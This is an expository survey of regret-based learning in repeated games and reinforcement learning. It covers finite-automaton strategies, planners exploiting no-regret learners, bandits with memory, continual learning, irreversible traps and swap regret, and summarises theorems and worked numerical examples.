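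Cooperation can survive even when the machines are large enough to count the rounds. Orton reports a later theorem by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis for a version in which a lone defector earns 4. In a game of n rounds, both players can average at least 3 − ε in equilibrium if at least one of them has fewer than 2^(nε/(6(1 + ε))) states. For 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.1, that is about 36,000 states. Each player uses up the other's memory by punishing it for failing to open with a long, complicated series of moves, which Rubinstein calls "a password to heaven". A machine that stores the whole series has no states left for counting the rounds.

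Neyman later extended this result well beyond cooperation in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. If the size of one machine grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, equilibria in long two-player games can come close to any achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. These theorems show that such arrangements are stable, but not how two players would come to agree on a password.

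Rubinstein let players use machines with any number of states. His players care first about their average payoff in an endless game, but between two machines that earn the same, they prefer the one with fewer states. Even this small preference means that two grim players are no longer in equilibrium. They never use the state in which they punish, so each would drop it, and a player facing a machine that can only cooperate earns more by defecting.

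The surviving pairs of machines use all their states. In one pair, the players take turns defecting, and each refuses to take its turn cooperating until the other has done so. With a payoff of 5 for a lone defector, each averages 2.5. In another pair, both defect in the first round to show that they can punish, and then cooperate forever, averaging 3. This works if a lone defector earns 4, because a machine that always defected would alternate between 4 and 1 and average 2.5. If a lone defector earns 5, that machine averages 3, as much as the cooperators, and needs only one state, so the arrangement breaks down. Rubinstein also found that steady mutual cooperation is impossible if players eventually drop any state they have stopped using, such as the one for defecting in the first round.

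### How a limited player can win

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, by Gilboa and Samet, studies a player with unlimited computing power whose opponent is a connected finite-state machine, meaning one that can get from any state to any other. This excludes the grim machine and makes experimenting safe, because no early move does permanent damage. The unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, one that is best whichever connected machine it meets. The machine's owner can exploit this, to the point of what Gilboa and Samet call blackmail, so the unlimited player does not necessarily benefit from its opponent's limits.

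Suppose a machine with seven states alternates between defecting and cooperating as long as the other player always cooperates. If the other player defects when the machine defects, the machine keeps defecting until the other player cooperates. If the other player defects when the machine cooperates, the machine defects for five rounds and then starts again.

Always cooperating earns the unlimited player (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 points per round. Always defecting soon yields only one point per round, and defecting whenever the machine cooperates earns 10 points every seven rounds, or 1.43 per round. The unlimited player's best response is therefore to always cooperate, which gives the machine an average of 4. A machine that could rethink its strategy would have trouble making its threat to punish defection credible. In a zero-sum game, the machine would have nothing to bargain with, and Gilboa and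 Samet show that the unlimited player can hold any finite machine down to the payoff the machine could have guaranteed itself.

Low policy regret offers no protection here. The player who submits has none, because no other strategy would have earned more against that machine.

### Predicting a player who predicts you

Two learners might instead try to predict each other's moves and play best responses. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play then approaches equilibrium if each player's beliefs give some weight to the strategy the other is actually using. John Nachbar argued in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that this condition is much harder to meet than it sounds.

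In matching pennies, one player, the matcher, wins if the two moves match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players consider the same natural set of deterministic strategies, and that the matcher can learn to predict every strategy in it. Her best response is to predict the next move and copy it. If this response were in the set, then the set, being natural, would also contain the strategy of working out her next move and doing the opposite. She would lose to that strategy in every round and so would never learn to predict it, which contradicts the assumption. Her best response must therefore lie outside the set, so her opponent does not consider it.

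This is Putnam's construction again, with an opponent in place of the sequence. Nachbar's theorem covers many games and many sets of strategies, as long as the sets include simple variations of this kind. It doesn't apply when a player's best action is the same whatever the opponent does. For example, if players of the prisoner's dilemma care only about the current round, each should defect whatever they expect.

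Giving up exact best responses avoids the contradiction. Foster and Young (2003) proved that players can stay close to equilibrium most of the time if they hold a hypothesis about each other, replace it when it fails a statistical test, and respond to it with a little randomness. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) constructed a set of strategies that contains its own best responses. These strategies query an oracle about one another's behaviour, but no program can compute the oracle. It may answer at random when any definite answer would be wrong.

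One can also accept that a learner will be more complex than the strategies it considers. This is probably the most natural approach for limited agents, though it means that neither agent has the other in its comparison class. The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues are more complex in this way, and some pairs of them still settle into cooperation.

### Exploiting a learner with no regret

An opponent who knows a no-regret learner's algorithm can predict the learner and plan accordingly, while the learner makes no predictions about the opponent. This helps little in the prisoner's dilemma, because the learner ends up defecting whatever the opponent does. Such a planner can benefit more in some other games. In the following game, the first number in each cell is the planner's payoff and the second is the learner's.

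| | Learner plays X | Learner plays Y | Learner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays Up | 2, 0.1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Planner plays Down | 2, −1 | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |

If the planner commits to a fixed mixture of Up and Down and the learner responds as well as it can, the planner earns at most 2 per round. This maximum is called the planner's Stackelberg value. Suppose instead that the learner plays whichever action has the best record so far, which is roughly what weighted experts do. The planner plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500.

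After the first half, X has a record of 50, Y of −500 and Z of 0, so the learner plays X. In the second half, X loses its lead within about 50 rounds. Z then stays ahead until the end, because Y needs all 500 rounds to make up its deficit. The planner earns 4 points in each of about 450 rounds and averages 2.9 overall. The learner and the best fixed action both earn about 0, so the learner has almost no external regret. But each time it played Z, it would have earned a point by playing Y instead.

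*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) explains that a planner cannot earn much more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, for each action it played. Reacting faster to change is not enough to limit the planner in this way. The paper describes a game with three actions per player in which the learner has low regret on every stretch of rounds, yet the planner can earn 1/2 per round, above its Stackelberg value of 1/3.

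Finding the best plan can be very hard in larger games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time planner can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the payoff from the best sequence of actions. This holds even if the planner may randomise and is compared only with deterministic sequences. The result applies to weighted experts and to other learners that rarely play actions with clearly worse records.

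The proof turns a network into a game. The planner has to activate points before collecting rewards from them, and activating two linked points limits what it can collect. A good plan would therefore reveal a large set of points with no links between them. For some networks, it is NP-hard even to tell whether the largest such set has a certain size or is at least 128 times smaller.

This gives a learner only limited protection. In the hard games, the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, while the plan for the three-action game above took almost no computation. A planner who can't find the best plan may still find a profitable one. Planning is easy in zero-sum games, because the planner can play the best response to the learner's current mixture in every round. That earns at least the value of the game, and the learner's regret bound prevents any other plan from earning much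 more.

A learner is harder to protect when it has a budget. A bidder in advertising auctions, for instance, may spend its money too early or save it for opportunities that never come, and no learner with a budget can guarantee low regret on every sequence. Fikioris and colleagues designed a learner that forecasts the payoffs and costs of its actions and plays the best response it can afford. Its forecasts are accurate on average across the rounds in which it responds the same way, so a planner gains little by misleading it.

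Over T rounds, the planner's expected gain over its Stackelberg value, adjusted for budgets, is at most of the order of √T. The learner's regret over any stretch in which the planner's mixture stays fixed is also of the order of √T. The learner runs in polynomial time, but it has to randomise, because a planner who can simulate a deterministic learner wins every round of matching pennies, twice as often as it could by committing to a mixture.

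## Competing with strategies that have memory: a commuter and a small agent in a large environment

Strategies with memory can be hard to match even when nothing reacts to the learner. Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz (2014), in *Chasing Ghosts*, describe a driver who takes one of three routes to work each day and rates the trip from 0 to 1. One car makes no difference to the traffic, so the driver's choices don't affect how any route goes later. Someone recommends this rule:

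- If today's rating is between 1/3 and 2/3, take route 1 tomorrow.
- If it is below 1/6 or above 5/6, take route 2.
- Otherwise, take route 3.

The rule works very well if the driver starts on the right route, but the driver doesn't know which route that is. The comparison class therefore contains three strategies, which differ only in the route they take on the first day. Each is a finite-state machine with three states.

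A driver who heard every evening how all three routes had gone could work out what state each strategy would now be in and what it would have earned. The weighted-experts algorithm would then keep expected regret below about 75 over 10,000 days. The problem is much harder for a driver who sees only the outcome of the chosen route.

| What the driver learns each day | Lowest regret that anyone can guarantee over T days, up to constants |
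|---|---|
| How all three routes went | √T |
| How the chosen route went, and where each strategy would go next | √T |
| How the chosen route went | between T/log^(3/2) T and roughly T/log^(1/4) T |

The middle row would apply if three other drivers followed the three strategies and announced their routes every morning. Without those drivers, regret per day still goes to zero, but very slowly. When T rises from a thousand to a million, 1/√T falls to about a thirtieth of its original value, while 1/log^(3/2) T falls only to about a third.

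### The hidden bandit

Suppose the driver follows the rule for a month and then tries a different route for one day. The rule's next route depends on how the route it prescribed would have gone that day, which the driver didn't see. The driver can guess a route and follow the rule from there, but won't know whether the guess was right.

Feige and colleagues reduce this difficulty to a two-armed problem they call the hidden bandit. The learner is on the reference arm while it follows the best strategy in that strategy's correct state, and on the decoy arm otherwise. It can only stay or switch, and it sees its reward but not which arm it is on. Switching from the reference arm always leads to the decoy, and switching from the decoy leads to the reference arm with probability p. With k strategies of S states each, picking a strategy and a state at random gives p = 1/(kS).

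One might expect the driver to recognise the right path by its better ratings. In the hard case, however, ratings on both paths drift up and down together, and the right path is better by a small constant gap. Each day's rating is the rating of some earlier day plus a random step. The earlier day may be yesterday or long ago, and the pattern ensures that at most about log T of these links run from before any given switch to after it. The gap then follows from two constraints:

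1. To hide the effect of a switch across log T links, each random step has to be about log T times as large as the gap.
2. A rating is the sum of up to log T such steps, so it typically strays from the middle by about the gap times log T times √(log T). Ratings have to stay between 0 and 1.

The gap can therefore be about 1/log^(3/2) T. The driver spends a fixed share of days on the wrong path and loses about T/log^(3/2) T overall. A learner that knows which arm it is on, as in the game with switching costs, can combine the evidence from many switches, because every switch provides evidence about which arm is better. Here each switch starts a new period on an unknown arm, and almost all the evidence about that arm comes from the beginning and end of the period.

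To build this into the commuter's problem, Feige and colleagues let the three strategies follow separate paths that switch between routes at random every day. The size of each rating determines where the rule goes next, without changing the path's average. As a result, no fixed route is better than the others, and a driver who leaves a wrong path has an even chance of switching to the right one.

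Their own algorithm starts from an easy case, in which the reference arm always pays roughly the same. The learner switches arms now and then and records the average reward between switches. It then aims for the highest average recorded, switches whenever it gets clearly less, and lowers its target after many failed attempts, like the gambler with an aspiration level. The learner stays with the decoy only while it pays about as much as the target, so staying causes little regret.

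To handle rewards that vary, the algorithm uses a proof by Feige and colleagues that any long enough sequence of rewards looks nearly constant on most time scales, meaning that a typical block of days divides into shorter blocks with almost the same average. Unevenness on any scale adds to the variance of the rewards, and numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4, so only a limited number of scales can be uneven. The algorithm picks a scale at random and treats each block as the easy case.

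This takes so long because the number of scales grows only like log T. To guarantee that nine blocks in ten consist of ten parts whose averages are within 0.1 of the block's own average, the theorem requires more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ days. For three strategies with three states each, the algorithm's regret bound, ignoring constants, stays above the trivial limit of 1 per day until T has about 1.9 million digits.

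If the right path is better by exactly the same amount every day, a simpler method has regret of order T/log T. It switches with a probability that falls exponentially with the last rating, so it spends longer on the better path. Over a million days with p = 1/2, its bound limits the loss to about 0.15 per day. A driver who saw all three routes could keep the loss below 0.001.

So a class of strategies can be small and each strategy easy to run, yet the class can be almost impossible to compete with. Unlike the finite-state gambler, the driver has unlimited memory and computing power, but neither helps because the driver never gets the information needed to simulate the strategies side by side.

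### A small state in a large world

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) studies an agent that learns from a single endless stream of experience in an environment that may be far more complicated than the agent. The agent summarises its history as one of S states. After each step, a fixed rule computes the next state from the current state, the action and the observation, so the agent always knows its state, whatever actions it has taken.

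The example is a service station with room for one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free and finishes in any given step with probability 1/2. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present. The agent doesn't know that arrivals depend on the station's reputation. If each of the last twelve customers was served in one step, a new customer arrives as soon as the station is free. Otherwise, the chance of an arrival is about 10% per step.

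In the long run, always giving fast service earns $0.50 per step, while always giving slow service earns about $0.09. A manager who only occasionally tries fast service sees the cost but almost none of the benefit, because serving one customer in twelve slowly is enough to spoil the reputation. Dong and colleagues show that two simple agents that start with slow service never adopt anything else. One only estimates how often customers arrive and assumes this rate won't change. The other also tries a little fast service, but sees too little benefit to continue. In simulations, their agent eventually learned to do much better, even though it could not observe the reputation.

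This agent keeps a table of estimates, one for each pair of state and action, of the total reward to come, with later rewards counting for less. It takes the action with the highest estimate, then adjusts that estimate towards the reward received plus the value of the next state. A bonus, which shrinks as the agent gains experience with an action, keeps the estimates optimistic, so the agent tries actions it knows little about. The agent plans further ahead over time, but after a million steps it still looks only about 15 steps ahead.

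Dong and colleagues compare the agent with two classes of policies. The first contains every policy that chooses its action from the agent's state alone. The second contains every policy, however complicated, whose averaging time is at most some fixed τ. This means that, from every possible history and for every T, the policy's expected average reward over the next T steps is within τ/T of its long-run average.

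At the station, always giving fast service has an averaging time of about 54. Starting from a bad reputation, the station needs about 120 steps to attract and serve twelve new customers, and over those steps it earns about $54 less than it would at its long-run rate. The commuter's rule may have no finite averaging time, because if one starting route stays better forever, the average depends on the starting route no matter how much time passes.

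With A actions, the agent's regret after T steps against every policy with an averaging time of at most τ is at most

(120 · √(S · A · ln(2T²)) + 5τ) · T^(4/5) + 3Δ · T,

plus terms that matter less over long periods. The size of the environment does not appear. The agent estimates only S × A numbers, and the accuracy of each depends on how often the agent has been in that state and taken that action. It never tries to model the environment.

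The distortion, Δ, measures the effect of relevant information that the agent's state leaves out. Histories that lead to the same state can differ in the best future reward achievable after a given action, and Δ is the largest such difference over all states, actions and planning horizons of at least τ. The term 3Δ · T grows in proportion to T, so this loss is permanent. Compared with the best policy of any kind, the agent may lose up to 4Δ per step. In some environments, even the best policy that uses only the agent's state loses at least Δ per step, so a better learning method could not reduce the loss there below a quarter of the 4Δ bound.

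The distortion is zero if the state captures everything that matters. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole. The agent sees only how fast the cart and pole are moving, but it knows where they started, so it can add up the movements to get the current positions. Policies based on these positions and speeds do as well as those that use the whole history.

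At the service station, by contrast, a bad reputation costs about $54 even under the best policy, and the agent's state doesn't show the reputation. The distortion is therefore about 54, and the theorem allows a permanent loss of well over $100 per step at a station that can earn at most $0.50 per step on average. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain the agent's success there. Even with no distortion, the bound for two states and two actions would be worse than trivial for about the first 10¹⁷ steps. Dong and colleagues say that such bounds "tend to be very weak" and are useful mainly for qualitative insight. To get good results in a reasonable time, they had to tune how fast the agent's planning and optimism change.

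A designer can also leave the permanent loss out of the measure. *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025) defines regret only against the best policy in a chosen class. If that policy earns 0.02 less per step than the best policy overall, a learner with no regret still earns 20,000 less than the best policy overall over a million steps. The theory of regret can't show that this gap is small, so the paper defends its choice with evidence from operations research that many standard rules of thumb, which would make up the class, are close to optimal.

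### Learners that never finish

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) argues that agents much smaller than their world do not fit the standard picture, in which a learner's regret per step shrinks to zero and learning then ends. The paper sets the agent's goal as the highest long-run average reward within a limit on computation. Such an agent's regret, measured against an agent that knew everything relevant from the start, usually persists indefinitely.

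Limited agents may also do best to keep learning even in a world that never changes. For example, a courier who can remember only one district's map should replace it whenever deliveries move to another district, even though the streets stay the same. Forgetting the old map is a loss only if the courier is likely to go back. So *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) bounds a learner's error at the time it acts, instead of measuring how much it has forgotten about earlier tasks.

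The big world hypothesis is the idea that the world is too large for any agent to model. Kumar and colleagues impose a limit on the agent, but in *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive one from the fact that the agent is part of its environment. They consider environments that can run any program, such as the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, where an agent is a pattern in a finite part of the grid. They prove that such an agent, however large, is equivalent to a policy with a limited internal state in a partly hidden environment with infinitely many states.

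Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that any agent that stops learning is suboptimal, but only for one goal, which they call interactivity. Interactivity rewards an agent for behaviour that keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. It rewards continued learning almost by definition, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent with some other goal must keep learning.

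A small agent in a big world never returns to exactly the same situation, which makes it hard to say how much reward another policy would have earned from the start. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose judging the agent from the situations it reached. Like Dong and colleagues, they give it a fixed, finite set of states. At each step, they compare the reward the agent can expect over a fixed number of further steps with the reward it could expect if it followed another policy from that point on. They average the difference over all steps, and a well-adapted agent should bring this average to zero for every policy in the class.

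A player who always defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma does badly by this measure against tit-for-tat, although its external regret is zero. Over the next 20 rounds, switching to cooperation would earn 0 once and then 3 in each of the other 19 rounds, for a total of 57 points, while continuing to defect would earn 20. Against the grim player, who defects forever once the other player has defected, switching to cooperation would earn nothing, so after the first round the defector has no regret by this measure. Policy regret would still count everything lost by that first defection.

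Bowling and Elelimy point out that an agent that randomises enough can estimate these differences from its own experience. They concede that the measure can't rank two agents, because each is judged on the situations its own actions led to.

### Heaven and hell

That concession matters most when a mistake is permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to hell, where it receives 0 forever. Nothing indicates which is which. The comparison class contains two constant policies, "always take the first action" and "always take the second". If the agent takes the first action with probability q, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − q)T if that action leads to heaven and qT if it leads to hell, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the two cases.

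*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) notes that no algorithm does better, even one that knows the whole structure of the problem except the one fact. A simpler class wouldn't help either, because this one has only two members and neither needs memory. By Bowling and Elelimy's proposed measure, an agent in hell soon counts as well adapted, because every policy earns the same there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues object to all measures of this kind for this reason in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They write that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

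Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover. Leike makes this assumption precise by comparing an agent that follows the worst policy for a while and then switches to the best with one that follows the best policy throughout. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected future rewards fades. Requiring a finite averaging time has a similar effect. No policy has a finite averaging time in the heaven-and-hell problem, because its future average reward is 0 after one history and 1 after another.

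A learner designed for recoverable worlds can be dangerous in other worlds. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that algorithms with regret guarantees for sufficiently general classes of environments enter every trap they encounter, because they try everything. Kosoy lets the agent hand control to an adviser instead. If the adviser takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can learn to do as well as the best policy, even though the adviser doesn't. The proof covers a finite number of possible environments, each with finitely many states.

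Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same one twice. It asks a mentor what to do when its situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. Both its regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than T. However, the comparison class contains only the mentor's policy, which may not be a good one. The bound also weakens quickly as it takes more numbers to describe a situation. With ten numbers, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

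### Guarantees or a good prior?

Kosoy's wider research programme aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligence in which an agent provably has low regret in every environment of some broad class. No agent can do this in all environments, so Kosoy has to make assumptions about the world. A critic proposed dropping the guarantee and having the agent maximise its expected reward under a prior, meaning a probability for each way the world might be.

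The two approaches treat the heaven-and-hell problem differently. Kosoy's approach has to exclude at least one of the two worlds from the class. The critic saw no reason to exclude either, since an agent that thinks the first action is 90% likely to lead to heaven should take it. Its expected regret is T/10, and no policy can reduce that.

Kosoy replied that an agent's success should not be a coincidence. An agent with an unlucky prior may be paralysed. If it thinks that lifting its left arm might send it to hell, it never lifts the arm and never finds out. Even a 1% probability of hell is enough to stop it when lifting the arm would raise the reward from 0.50 to 0.505 per round forever. The critic answered that evolution has selected the priors that work out of many. Kosoy thought this didn't explain why any simple prior works well in our world for an agent with limited computation. An agent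 with unlimited computation could start out knowing the laws of physics, if they are simple, and calculate the rest.

They also disagreed about exploration. Finding the policy with the highest expected reward is usually infeasible, even with only a few hypotheses. Posterior sampling takes less computation and has low regret in worlds without traps. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a period as if that hypothesis were true, and then updates. The critic pointed out that if such an agent gave a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial, it would start one with a probability of 5% in each period. If the probability stayed at 5%, the chance of war within 20 periods would be 64%. Kosoy expected a suitable learner to discard that hypothesis first, but had only a sketch of how it would do so.

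People avoid some traps without trying them. The critic argued that nobody learns to prevent nuclear war by trial and error. Kosoy agreed, but thought that this knowledge came from earlier, safer exploration, and hoped to describe worlds in which agents learn enough about each danger before they reach it. The critic doubted that our world reliably lets agents do this.

In a class of environments without traps, an agent that maximises expected reward and gives every environment some probability also ends up with low regret in each of them. The two standards, expected reward and regret, conflict when mistakes are permanent. The critic has the better case there, because the agent has to act even though low regret can't be guaranteed without help or an assumption about the world. But the critic's approach doesn't protect against a bad prior, and nobody has shown how to find a good one for an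 agent with limited computation.

Neither standard covers a world that the designer left out of the class. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and the agent also observes a bit in each round. The agent takes the bad action until the bits stop alternating 0, 1, 0, 1, then takes the good action from then on. If the class contains only worlds in which each bit is drawn independently with fixed odds, the pattern soon breaks, and the agent loses at most a little more than two points on average in any of them. In a world where the bits always alternate, the agent never gets any reward. A learner with no external regret against the two constant actions can't fail in this way, because its guarantee doesn't depend on a list of possible worlds. However, that guarantee helps only where past actions don't affect later rewards.

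## Large games: comparing play with systematic changes to it

A learner with no external regret can still make the same mistake over and over. Suppose it chooses among three actions for 100 rounds.

| Rounds | Learner plays | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 51–100 | C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The learner earns 50 points. Always playing A or always playing B would also have earned 50, and always playing C only 25, so its external regret is zero. But if it had played B every time it played A, it would have earned 75. Swap regret is the most that a learner could have gained by replacing its actions according to a fixed rule φ:

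swap regret = max over φ of Σ [rₜ(φ(aₜ)) − rₜ(aₜ)].

Here aₜ is the learner's action in round t, and rₜ(a) is the reward for action a in that round. The learner's swap regret is 25, since no replacement for C would have helped. With three actions, there are 27 rules that assign each action a replacement, possibly itself. Three of these rules always give the same action, and external regret is the maximum over only those three.

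The rule "B instead of A" does well because the learner played A only in rounds when B would have been rewarded, so its own choices carry information about when to play B. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) explains the idea with a weather forecaster. If it rains on only 40% of the days for which the forecaster announced a 70% chance, the forecaster regrets not having replaced every 70% with 40%.

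### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for 99 rounds, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a tie. Both play rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeat, so every round is a tie. Any fixed choice would have won 33 rounds, lost 33 and tied 33, so neither player has any external regret. But either could have won every round by playing paper instead of rock, scissors instead of paper and rock instead of scissors, so each player's swap regret is 99.

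Suppose a mediator picks one of the 99 rounds at random and privately recommends to each player the action they played in it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player expects to gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. In a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in the 1970s, no player expects to gain by departing from the recommendation after hearing it. The 99 rounds form a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the other player heard "rock" too and would gain by playing paper.

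A player's expected gain from using a rule to change the mediator's recommendations equals that player's regret per round against the rule. So the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria if every player has no external regret, and the set of correlated equilibria if every player has no swap regret.

Players can benefit from this kind of coordination. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where both players lose a point when they tie, players who choose at random lose a third of a point per round on average. A mediator who picks evenly among the six combinations without ties raises the average to zero, and a player told to play rock can't gain by playing anything else.

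Greenwald and Jafari's *A General Class of No-Regret Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria* generalizes these two cases. Any set Φ of changes to the learner's play defines a kind of regret and a corresponding kind of equilibrium. A larger set makes the standard stricter and leaves fewer equilibria.

*No-Regret Learning in Convex Games* (Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, 2008) extended the framework to games with a continuous range of strategies. Many later papers build on its method, which repeats the same three steps each round.

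1. An ordinary algorithm for external regret treats the changes as its actions and picks one, or a weighted average of several. Call the result φ.
2. The learner finds a strategy that φ leaves as it is, and plays it.
3. The learner sees the rewards, works out what each change would have earned, and updates the algorithm.

For example, if φ moves 20% of A's probability to B and 10% of B's to A, the learner plays A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, so the two movements cancel. Because φ doesn't alter the strategy, the learner earns exactly what it would have earned by applying φ. Its regret against the best change in Φ is therefore the external regret of the algorithm in step 1.

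With N actions there are Nᴺ possible swaps, and the logarithm of that number is N ln N. For 1,000 actions, the experts bound guarantees an external regret of at most 0.1 per round after about 350 rounds, and a swap regret of at most 0.1 per round after about 350,000 rounds. The computation is manageable because the weight of each swap is a product of weights for pairs of actions, and there are only a million pairs.

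### Hindsight rationality

In a game such as poker, a strategy is a plan for every possible situation. A player with 100 two-way decisions has up to 2¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 10³⁰. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm behind several superhuman poker programs, keeps external regret low over all these plans by running a small learner at each decision point. Keeping regret low against every way of swapping one whole plan for another is much harder.

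In *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020), Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues call a learner *hindsight rational* relative to a set of changes if it has no regret against them. They recommend this standard for games with more than two players or without strictly opposed interests. In those games, playing one's part in a Nash equilibrium (a set of independently chosen strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) guarantees nothing if the others don't play theirs. Hindsight rationality depends on how well the learner did against the moves the others actually made, even if those moves were poor.

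It matters a great deal which set of changes we compare play with. Morrill and colleagues use the example of a driver who receives directions through a city to compare two kinds of change. In the first, the driver ignores the directions at a single junction and then follows them again. In the second, the driver follows them up to some point and ignores them for the rest of the trip.

Suppose a woman and her partner are going to one of two events. She gets 2 points if they meet at her favourite, 1 if they meet at his, and 0 if they miss each other. Beforehand, she can privately upgrade their seats for free, which adds a point if they meet. A mediator never recommends the upgrade, and sends them both to her favourite half the time and to his the other half, so she averages 1.5 points. If she upgraded the seats but still went where the mediator sent her, she would average 2.5. But if she had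 to ignore the mediator after upgrading, she would meet her partner only half the time and average at most 1.5.

In another game, a player chooses "in" or "out" twice and earns a point only by choosing "in" both times. If the mediator recommends "out" both times, changing a single decision earns nothing, but ignoring the mediator from the start and choosing "in" both times earns the point. So a player can be rational relative to either kind of change and still miss an easy gain from the other.

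CFR itself has a weakness of this sort. In one test, Morrill and colleagues used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose on a tie. After choosing, one player also predicts whether the other will play rock, and a correct "rock" earns three times the bonus of a correct "not rock". Learners in this game tend to fall into a cycle that avoids ties, so a player who has just chosen rock should predict "not rock". But CFR rates each prediction by how often the opponent plays rock overall, about a third of the time, and does not account for what the player's own choice reveals. It therefore rates "rock" higher even when the player has just chosen rock. In the experiments, CFR's regret against changes that use the player's own choice stopped shrinking.

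In *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2021), Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues generalised CFR to handle richer sets of deviations, or systematic changes to play, and tested eight versions on nine benchmark games. Versions with larger sets usually scored higher. In Sheriff, a two-player game with scores from −6 to +6, the weakest version averaged 0.28 points against opponents whose play was fixed in advance, and the version with the largest set averaged 0.91. When the opponents were also learning, the same two versions averaged 0.00 and 0.38, but most of the others scored almost as much as the best.

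Larger sets also made each update slower. A change in the largest set can depend on every recommendation so far. With three actions at each of ten successive decisions, a single decision point can have 59,049 possible memories. A smaller set that averaged 0.82 in the first Sheriff test needs only about 30.

### All swaps, at a price

Until 2023, the known methods for keeping swap regret low needed at least as many rounds as there were plans. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) presented a method for which the number of rounds depends only on the logarithm of the number of plans. Peng and Rubinstein independently found such a method.

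Suppose an ordinary learner needs M rounds to reduce its external regret per round to ε. One version of the new method runs three such learners for M³ rounds. The slow learner changes its plan every M² rounds, the middle one every M rounds and the fast one every round. Whenever the slow or middle learner changes its plan, the next faster learner restarts. In each round, the player follows one of the three at random.

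If we replace one of the slow learner's plans, the replacement can't earn more than the best fixed plan for the M² rounds in question, and the middle learner came within ε of that plan. The gain is therefore at most ε plus the middle learner's lead over the slow one. Likewise, replacing one of the middle learner's plans gains at most ε plus the fast learner's lead over it. Replacing one of the fast learner's plans gains at most 1 minus what that learner earned. When we add the three gains, the middle and fast learners' earnings cancel, leaving at most 1 + 2ε. The player follows each learner a third of the time, so swap regret per round is below 1/3 + ε.

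With d learners, the bound is 1/d + ε after Mᵈ rounds. For 2¹⁰⁰ plans and the best choice of d and ε, it gives these figures.

| Target regret per round | Rounds, against fixed plans | Rounds, against all swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 139 | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 0.2 | 870 | 10²⁷ |
| 0.1 | 3,500 | 10⁶¹ |

For a target of 0.1, the bound from weighting every swap is smaller, at about 4 × 10³³ rounds, but that learner would have to keep a weight for every pair of plans. The new method needs little more computation per round than CFR. For any fixed target, its total running time is polynomial in the size of the game, which made it the first efficient way to approximate correlated equilibria in games with many steps. However, the table suggests that this guarantee has little practical use for any target that a player would care about.

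Some of this cost is unavoidable. Dagan and colleagues proved that with N actions, an adversary can force any learner to spend either about N/ε² rounds or a number exponential in a power of 1/ε. Their proof didn't cover games with many steps, where similar plans earn similar rewards and the adversary can't set the reward of each plan separately. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, got round this with plans chosen at random. Any two of them agree on about half of their decisions, so the adversary can reward one plan and leave the others close to zero. In a game tree of size m, the learner may need at least

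exp(c · min{m^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)}) rounds, for some constant c,

however much computing power it has. This rules out any bound that is polynomial in both m and 1/ε, but it hardly restricts games of ordinary size. Even for an ε of one millionth, ε^(−1/6) is only 10.

The lower bound concerns a learner that faces an adversary. Linear programming quickly finds a correlated equilibrium in games small enough to write out as a table. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) showed that there is probably no fast method for some larger games, even for a central computer that knows the whole game. In the paper's main example, two players pick points x and y, each with d coordinates. The first player wants x to be close to y, and the second wants y to be close to f(x), where f is a given function. At a Nash equilibrium, both play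 a fixed point of f, and nobody knows a fast way to find one in general.

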